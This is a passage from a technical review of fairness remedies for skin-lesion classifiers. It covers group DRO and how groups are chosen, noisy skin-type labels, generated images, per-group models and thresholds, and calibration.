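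Before choosing skin types as groups, a developer can check whether a gap remains after weighting the groups to have the same disease mix. Pfohl and colleagues recommend such weighted comparisons and show that if a disease looks the same in every group and differs only in how common it is, a network given only the image will have the same sensitivity in each. DeepDerm's much lower sensitivity on dark skin in DDI therefore needs another explanation, possibly the larger share of uncommon cancers among those images.

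### Groupings that helped and groupings that did not

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* tests the choice of groups directly. Its design is based on a chest X-ray classifier that performed better on one sex. Balancing men and women did not remove the difference. Later work traced it to the network's use of chest drains and heart-monitor wires as shortcuts, since these appeared in different proportions of men and women.

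The researchers recreated this situation with handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker, and the two populations were women and men. In every dataset, the shortcut agreed with the correct answer in 95% of training examples from one population and 80% from the other, but in only half of the test examples.

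They then trained networks with group DRO, balancing and two other methods, changing only how they defined the groups. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four datasets. Where groups were used, the accuracy is also averaged over group DRO and balancing.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy, worse-served population | Gap between populations |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random | 0.693 | 0.075 |
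| Population | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Population and answer | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| Shortcut and answer | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Shortcut, answer and population | 0.792 | 0.020 |
| Shortcut and answer, half the group labels wrong | 0.741 | 0.056 |

Grouping by population did not narrow the gap between populations, but grouping by shortcut and label halved it. Using the wrong groups lowered performance by about 0.01, which is within the variation between runs, although grouping by population lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

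Reweighting the two populations fails because, whatever weights a developer chooses, the shortcut agrees with the answer in 80% to 95% of the weighted training data, compared with 50% of the test data. Grouping by both shortcut and answer separates the examples where the two disagree, so weighting the groups equally brings agreement to exactly 50%. The researchers calculated how closely each grouping could match the test data and found that this predicted performance well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97.

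Group DRO's weights would also be misleading here. A network that relied entirely on the shortcut would make errors on 5% of the training examples from one population and 20% from the other, so group DRO would give more weight to the second. But on the test data, the network would fail on half the examples from each population.

These results apply to skin images only where a shortcut causes the gap. The study included no skin images and did not test gaps caused by scarce data, wrong diagnoses or diseases that look different on different skin. It also used the same training settings for every method, so it did not tune regularisation for group DRO.

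Skin images contain likely shortcuts. Attia and Mukherjee point out that doctors tend to place rulers beside lesions that worry them, and that the dark corners of a dermoscopic image vary with the device and so can indicate which clinic took the image. Grouping by skin type would miss both shortcuts unless they were closely tied to skin type. But Attia and Mukherjee also describe how skin tone can itself be a shortcut. If one diagnosis appears more often on light skin, a network can treat the surrounding skin as evidence for that diagnosis. In that case, the right groups would combine skin type and diagnosis. The link between skin type and malignancy is weak in Fitzpatrick17k, which may be one reason group DRO gained so little there.

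### How reliable are skin-type labels?

*The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* points out that a tan changes a person's skin tone but not their Fitzpatrick type. Annotators working from photographs can judge only the tone, and they often disagree. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which is not a dermatology dataset, reports that annotators using a ten-step scale chose the same step 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), three non-experts could hardly tell types III and IV apart in images of faces, so the researchers merged the two types. Merging removes disagreements between types III and IV, but annotators can still disagree over whether a face is type II or III, or type IV or V.

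Random mistakes of this kind make group DRO less effective, but not useless. If annotators in the earlier example of 950 light-skin and 50 dark-skin images label 5% of the light-skin images as dark and 20% of the dark-skin images as light, the "dark" group has about 88 images, of which only 40 show dark skin. Classifier A's measured error in this group is then 21% instead of 40%, and B's is 10% instead of 12%, so group DRO still selects B. If group DRO put all the weight on the "dark" group, dark-skin images would get only 46% of it, compared with 5% under ERM.

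Automatic estimates of skin tone can make less random mistakes. Many use the individual typology angle, for which *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) gives the formula

angle = arctan[(*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*] × 180/π

where *L*\* is lightness and *b*\* is the position between blue and yellow. A larger angle means lighter skin. With *L*\* = 65 and *b*\* = 15, the angle is 45°. A shadow that lowers *L*\* to 57 reduces it to 25°, which moves the skin from "light" to "tan" on the usual scale. Including the lesion by mistake has a similar effect. If a lesion with an *L*\* of 40 fills 30% of the measured area, the average *L*\* is 57.5 and the angle 27°. The same study cites a comparison of four estimation methods for dermoscopic images that found substantial disagreement between them.

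Skin-tone errors caused by the lesion are worse than those caused by shadows, because a lesion's size and colour are related to its diagnosis. These errors would put light-skinned patients with large, dark lesions in the dark-skin group. If the network classifies those lesions poorly, group DRO gives the group extra weight for reasons unrelated to dark skin. If it classifies them well, the group's average loss falls, and group DRO may give dark-skinned patients too little weight.

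The number of groups also matters. In the study of label granularity, networks trained on a mixture of types I–IV had an AUC of 0.84 on types I–II, and those trained only on types I–II had an AUC of 0.87. Both training sets had 165 images, so the mixture contained fewer images of types I–II, which may explain the difference better than the coarser label. For group DRO, merging types can hide a high loss in one of them, while splitting them produces groups too small to estimate the loss reliably.

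The networks trained on balanced data in this study performed worse on types I–II (AUC 0.83) than on types V–VI (AUC 0.93), so the darkest skin is not always the worst-served group. The study did not test group DRO, which might well have moved weight towards the lightest skin.

### Annotations that depend on skin tone

In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (October 2026) examined labels of visible signs, such as redness or scaling, on 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick17k. They compared light skin (types I–II) with dark skin (types V–VI) within the same disease. The odds that annotators had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If annotators marked redness on 60% of light-skin images of a disease, this ratio would imply about 20% on dark skin. Annotators marked darkened and lightened patches much more often on dark skin, with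 odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Two signs that do not depend on colour showed no clear difference.

Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so annotators probably missed some of it. The difference in pigment changes may be partly real. Li and colleagues tried to confirm that redness had been missed by using captions checked by other dermatologists, but they had too few images to tell.

A network trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on unseen images, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness. Three standard methods for finding wrong labels had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65 in finding redness that the captions mentioned but the labels left out. Using only how common redness was in each disease gave an AUC of 0.72. A likely reason the three methods did worse is that the network had learned to make the same omissions as the annotators.

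These labels describe signs rather than diagnoses, but a similar pattern in diagnoses could make group DRO give dark skin too little weight. Random errors draw too much weight to a group, but the network can learn to copy consistent errors. The loss on dark skin would then fall, and group DRO would move weight to other groups. Biopsy-based labels, like those in DDI, are the best protection against such errors.

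Li and colleagues also relied on an independent audit that found inconsistent skin-type labels and many near-duplicates in Fitzpatrick17k. Removing the duplicates left 11,394 of the dataset's 16,577 images. Scores for models trained and tested on random splits of the full dataset may therefore be too high.

### Do imperfect groups still help?

Developers rarely know exactly why a network fails, but some evidence suggests that a group correlated with the cause may be good enough. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, grouping by shortcut and answer still beat ERM when half the group labels were wrong. Sagawa and colleagues found that lipstick was a reasonable substitute for sex in CelebA.

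Correlation between the groups and the shortcut's failures is not enough, though. In the same study, the shortcut failed four times as often in one population as in the other, yet grouping by population did not help. The deciding factor is the share of each group's images that need more weight, as with the image sources that stood in for skin type in DeepDerm's training.

Skin-type groups, even with noisy labels, are therefore a sensible choice when the network learns too little from dark skin in general, but a poor one when rulers, cameras or rare diseases cause most of the errors. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* advises developers to investigate the errors first, and suggests that ERM may be the better choice when the cause is unknown. A developer could compare validation errors by disease, camera, artefact and skin type, then use the grouping that best concentrates the errors.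 With only a handful of cancers on the darkest skin, however, the developer could easily choose the wrong grouping.

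## Experiments that change the data, the model or the decision threshold instead

Some of the largest improvements so far came from networks that still minimised an average loss, such as those fine-tuned on DDI or trained with SWAD. Other researchers also kept the average loss but generated extra training images, trained a separate model for each group, or adjusted the scores and thresholds of a trained network. The main studies of these remedies do not report results for group DRO, so the remedies can only be compared with it indirectly.

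The remedies differ in what they require:

| Remedy | Needed for training or tuning | Needed for each new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels | Photograph |
| Generated images | Labelled images for the generator, with group labels to produce images of a chosen group | Photograph |
| A separate model for each group | Group labels | Photograph and group |
| One network with parts for each group | Group labels | Photograph |
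| A threshold for each group | Validation images with group labels and diagnoses | Photograph and group |
| Recalibration | Diagnosed cases from the clinic, with group labels if done by group | Photograph, and group if done by group |

### Generated images

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by a label such as "melanoma, male".

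Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained such a model on 16,530 American teledermatology cases and on unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia. They generated images evenly across the sexes, age bands or skin types, but kept each disease as common as in the real data. Their classifier then trained on 25% real and 75% generated images, so it minimised

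0.25 × average loss on real images + 0.75 × average loss on generated images

This is still an average, but over a different mix of patients. In the example with 950 light-skin and 50 dark-skin images, the share of dark skin would rise from 5% to about 39%, and ERM would select classifier B. Balancing shifts the mix in a similar way by repeating the same 50 images. A generator can add variety, but it still has to learn what cancer looks like on dark skin from the few labelled examples in the collection.

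In the hardest test, the training data contained at most 100 images of the less common sex. Compared with training only on real images, training with generated images raised sensitivity to three skin cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma) by 27.3% on held-out American cases and by 63.5% on 6,639 Australian images. These are relative increases, not percentage points. On the Australian images, the gap between the sexes shrank 7.5-fold, from about 5 percentage points to less than 1.

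In the comparison, balancing the data by showing images of the rarer sex more often slightly narrowed the gap and improved sensitivity. Randomly distorting the training images in two standard ways at once also raised sensitivity but widened the gap. Ktena and colleagues used ERM throughout because, they write, no other method consistently beats it when the data change. They did not try combining generated images with group DRO, though this is possible.

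The main result concerns sex, not skin type. Neither new collection had skin-type labels, so the researchers could measure the skin-type gap only on held-out American cases, where generated images narrowed it or left it about the same. The generator had also been trained on unlabelled images from the Australian collection, so the test was not fully external. The improvement may not depend on this, because in a chest X-ray experiment the gap between the sexes shrank by 45% even though the generator was not trained on any images from the new source.

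Performance for well-served patients seems to fall only slightly. Ktena and colleagues mention a minor decline when the training data were less skewed. It is less clear which diseases the headline figures cover, because their 2023 preprint reports the same percentages but counts urticaria (hives) as a fourth high-risk condition.

Three dermatologists judged only about half of 488 generated images good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended disease 56% of the time, close to the 54% for other dermatologists on real images. A generated "melanoma" that doesn't look like one adds a mislabelled image to the training data, and this risk is highest for rare combinations. According to the preprint, the training set had fewer than 50 melanomas.

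In *DermDiff*, Munia and Imran (2025) directly tested the use of generated images for dark skin. They adapted a general image generator to Fitzpatrick17k and produced 60,000 images, with 10,000 for each combination of three skin-tone groups and two diagnoses (benign or malignant). They then trained classifiers and measured their AUCs on DDI.

| Training images | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
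|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| ISIC | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Real and generated | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The AUC rose in every group compared with training on Fitzpatrick17k, but the gap between the highest and lowest group AUCs stayed at 0.20. The AUC of 0.58 on types V–VI is still poor, and the improvement could be due to chance because that group had so few cancers. Munia and Imran don't specify which real images they combined with the generated ones. If they used both ISIC and Fitzpatrick17k, some of the gain may come from having more real data.

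Light-skinned patients did worse on other image collections. On Derm7pt's clinical photographs, the AUC for the darkest group rose from 0.58 with Fitzpatrick17k alone to 0.70, while the AUC for the lightest group fell from 0.68 to 0.61. The skin-tone groupings are doubtful, because Munia and Imran assigned them with a network that recognised only 40% of the type V–VI images in DDI.

Carrión and Norouzi (2026) later reported much higher scores in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, after expanding DDI more than 400-fold with generated images. Their classifier reached 86.4% accuracy on DDI after training only on generated images, and 90.9% after fine-tuning on real ones. Since 74% of DDI's lesions are benign, labelling every lesion benign would give 74% accuracy on the full collection. The generated images also derive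 from DDI, so the results are weak evidence of how the classifier would perform at another hospital.

### A model for each group

If one network performs badly on two groups, a developer could train a separate network for each, but each network would have fewer images to learn from. In *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* (2026), Xu, Duan and colleagues measured how much training on the other group's images helps. They trained networks on different subsets of Fitzpatrick17k to recognise 114 conditions, then tested them separately on light skin (types I–III) and dark skin (types IV–VI).

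Accuracy on light skin was highest after training on types I–IV, 2.1% better than after training on all six types. Including some images of darker skin helped, but adding the darkest types, V and VI, made accuracy slightly worse. For dark skin, training only on light-skin images worked better than training only on dark-skin images, probably because there were about twice as many light-skin images. The 2.1% figure may be too high, since it comes from the training subset that did best on the test images.

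In this task, performance was worse on light skin even though it was the larger group, so group DRO with these two groups would probably have given more weight to the majority. Most of the 114 conditions are not cancers, so this result does not contradict the poor results for cancer on dark skin in DDI.

Xu and colleagues then developed SPARE, which trains a model for each group on all the images but gives each image its own weight. For the light-skin model, the weight depends on two distances. One is how much an image must change before the model's diagnosis changes, because borderline cases are the most useful for learning. The other is how much it must change before a second network classifies the skin as light, which is zero if it already does. By default, both distances count equally:

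weight = exp[−(0.5 × distance to another diagnosis + 0.5 × distance to the target group)]

A dark-skin image with distances of 0.2 and 0.6 gets a weight of 0.67. An equally borderline image that the second network already classifies as light gets 0.90.

In an earlier paper, *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* (2025), the same team built FairMoE, a single network whose layers each contain one "expert" per group. A router sends each image to an expert at every layer. An extra loss term trains the router to match experts to groups, though images near the boundary between groups can go to either expert. This term uses group labels, but the trained network takes only the photograph as input.

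The table combines results from the two papers for the same network designs. The figures are F1 scores.

| Training | Fitzpatrick17k, light | Fitzpatrick17k, dark | ISIC 2019, younger | ISIC 2019, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.449 | 0.490 | 0.687 | 0.766 |
| Separate models, own group's images only | 0.453 | 0.492 | 0.688 | 0.762 |
| SPARE | 0.488 | 0.517 | 0.724 | 0.789 |
| FairMoE | 0.486 | 0.522 | 0.725 | 0.788 |

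Both methods improved every group, so there was no levelling down. Separate models trained without images from other groups gained almost nothing. When Xu and colleagues replaced SPARE's individual weights with one weight per group, only about a fifth of the improvement on Fitzpatrick17k remained. Group DRO also gives every image in a group the same weight at any one step, so it might miss most of this benefit too.

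SPARE's scores measure performance when every patient gets the right model, because the researchers tested each group with its own. In a clinic, a doctor would have to enter the patient's group or a network would have to predict it. Photographs only partly reveal skin type, so automatic selection would send some patients to the wrong model. Neither paper removed the near-duplicates from Fitzpatrick17k.

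The main drawback of training separate models is the extra computation. Xu and colleagues found that two models sharing about half their layers kept all of the gain on dark skin and about three-quarters of it on light skin. They accept that training a model for every combination of age, sex and skin type is not feasible. A model for type VI skin alone would also have very few cancers to tune its weights on.

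### Why equal AUCs can hide unequal misses

AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a group, while the number of missed cancers also depends on where the scores lie relative to the threshold. Suppose four cancers on light skin score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and four benign lesions score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. On dark skin, a matching set of lesions gets half these scores. The order is the same, so the AUC is 0.94 in both groups. But a threshold of 0.38 catches all four cancers on light skin and only one on dark skin. Lowering the threshold to 0.19 for dark skin would also catch all four, with one false alarm in each group.

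Real classifiers show a milder version of this. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, tested the three best models from the ISIC 2020 competition on its 10,982 test images. The third-placed model had an AUC of 0.952 for women and 0.953 for men. At a threshold that caught 95% of all melanomas, it caught 91% of those in women and 97% in men. It also raised fewer false alarms for women, which suggests that women's scores were generally lower. The model missed only about eight melanomas in women and five in men, so the difference in sensitivity could be partly chance.

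AUC and accuracy at a fixed threshold can move in opposite directions. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) added 808 generated images of dark skin to 17,728 ISIC images. The AUC on validation images fell from 0.977 to 0.948, but classification at a fixed threshold improved.

Before retraining with group DRO, a developer can compare the AUCs within each group. If the AUCs are similar but sensitivity differs, changing the decision threshold may be enough, though this would not have helped DeepDerm on dark skin.

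### Separate thresholds by skin type

In *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025), Stothers, Xu and colleagues tested a separate threshold for each skin type on a different task, outlining psoriasis in photographs. The network gives each pixel a probability of being diseased, and the outline includes the pixels above the threshold. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.001 to 0.99 on one set of images, chose the best for each skin type, then tested those on other patients.

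The outlines were scored by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. Using a separate threshold for each skin type raised the score for type VI from 0.48 to 0.59 in one network, from 0.56 to 0.66 in a second and from 0.54 to 0.59 in a third. The best threshold for type VI was consistently lower than for the other types, so a common threshold left out diseased skin in type VI images.

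The collection had only 16 images of type VI, about six of them in the test set. Scores fell slightly for some other groups, such as type IV, which went from 0.69 to 0.66 in the first network. In principle, a separate threshold should not harm a group, but one chosen on few images may suit new patients less well than the shared one.

Cancer diagnosis is harder because there is no single best threshold. Lowering the threshold for patients with dark skin catches more of their cancers but also sends more of them for unnecessary biopsies. Patients in other groups are not harmed unless the extra referrals take up appointments they need.

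Separate thresholds also require knowing each patient's skin type. Stothers and colleagues argue that automatic classifiers can provide this with almost no extra effort, citing accuracy above 95%. Munia and Imran report 40% accuracy on the darkest skin in DDI, so the higher figure may not carry over to new photographs. Having a doctor assess skin type in person would be safer.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that one in five lesions with a predicted risk of 20% is malignant. Dominique and colleagues tested the calibration of the classifier that won the ISIC 2020 challenge, using the ISIC 2020 images and PROVE-AI, a set of 603 images from a New York cancer centre, including 95 of melanomas. They trained auxiliary models to use age, sex, body site and other information to predict where the classifier's risk estimates would be wrong.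 They then checked whether the predicted errors appeared in cases held back from the auxiliary models, and which information mattered most for finding them.

The winning classifier was miscalibrated on both collections. On ISIC 2020, the evidence that it overestimated risk was much stronger than the evidence for underestimation. Apart from the predicted risk, age was the most important factor on both collections, and skin type was not a strong factor on PROVE-AI.

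This result offers little reassurance about dark skin, because PROVE-AI has only 22 images of skin type IV and none of types V–VI. The test also counted any departure from perfect calibration as an error, so it can detect miscalibration too small to matter to a patient.

Giving the network the patient's age and sex as well as the photograph helped only in part. The winning entry combined 90 networks, some of which used this extra information. In one of those networks, age was no longer a leading factor in overestimated risk on ISIC 2020, but it was a leading factor on PROVE-AI.

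Calibration can also suffer when a developer reweights the training images. About 2.4% of the ISIC 2020 test images show melanoma. In that set, a lesion whose appearance is ten times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions has about a 20% chance of being melanoma. A network trained on equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions would estimate 91%. Group DRO can cause the same distortion when its groups are defined partly by diagnosis, because it changes how much weight malignant images get in training.

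Recalibration can correct this without retraining. Applying the same increasing function to all scores preserves their order, which leaves the AUC unchanged. Using a separate function for each group preserves the order within groups but can change which patients exceed a common threshold. If a classifier overestimates risk in older patients, correcting it lowers their scores, and an unchanged threshold will then miss more of their cancers. The developer must choose the threshold again after recalibrating, and repeat both steps for clinics with a different prevalence. Prevalence can differ widely between datasets; melanomas make up 16% of the images in PROVE-AI, nearly seven times their share in the ISIC 2020 test set.
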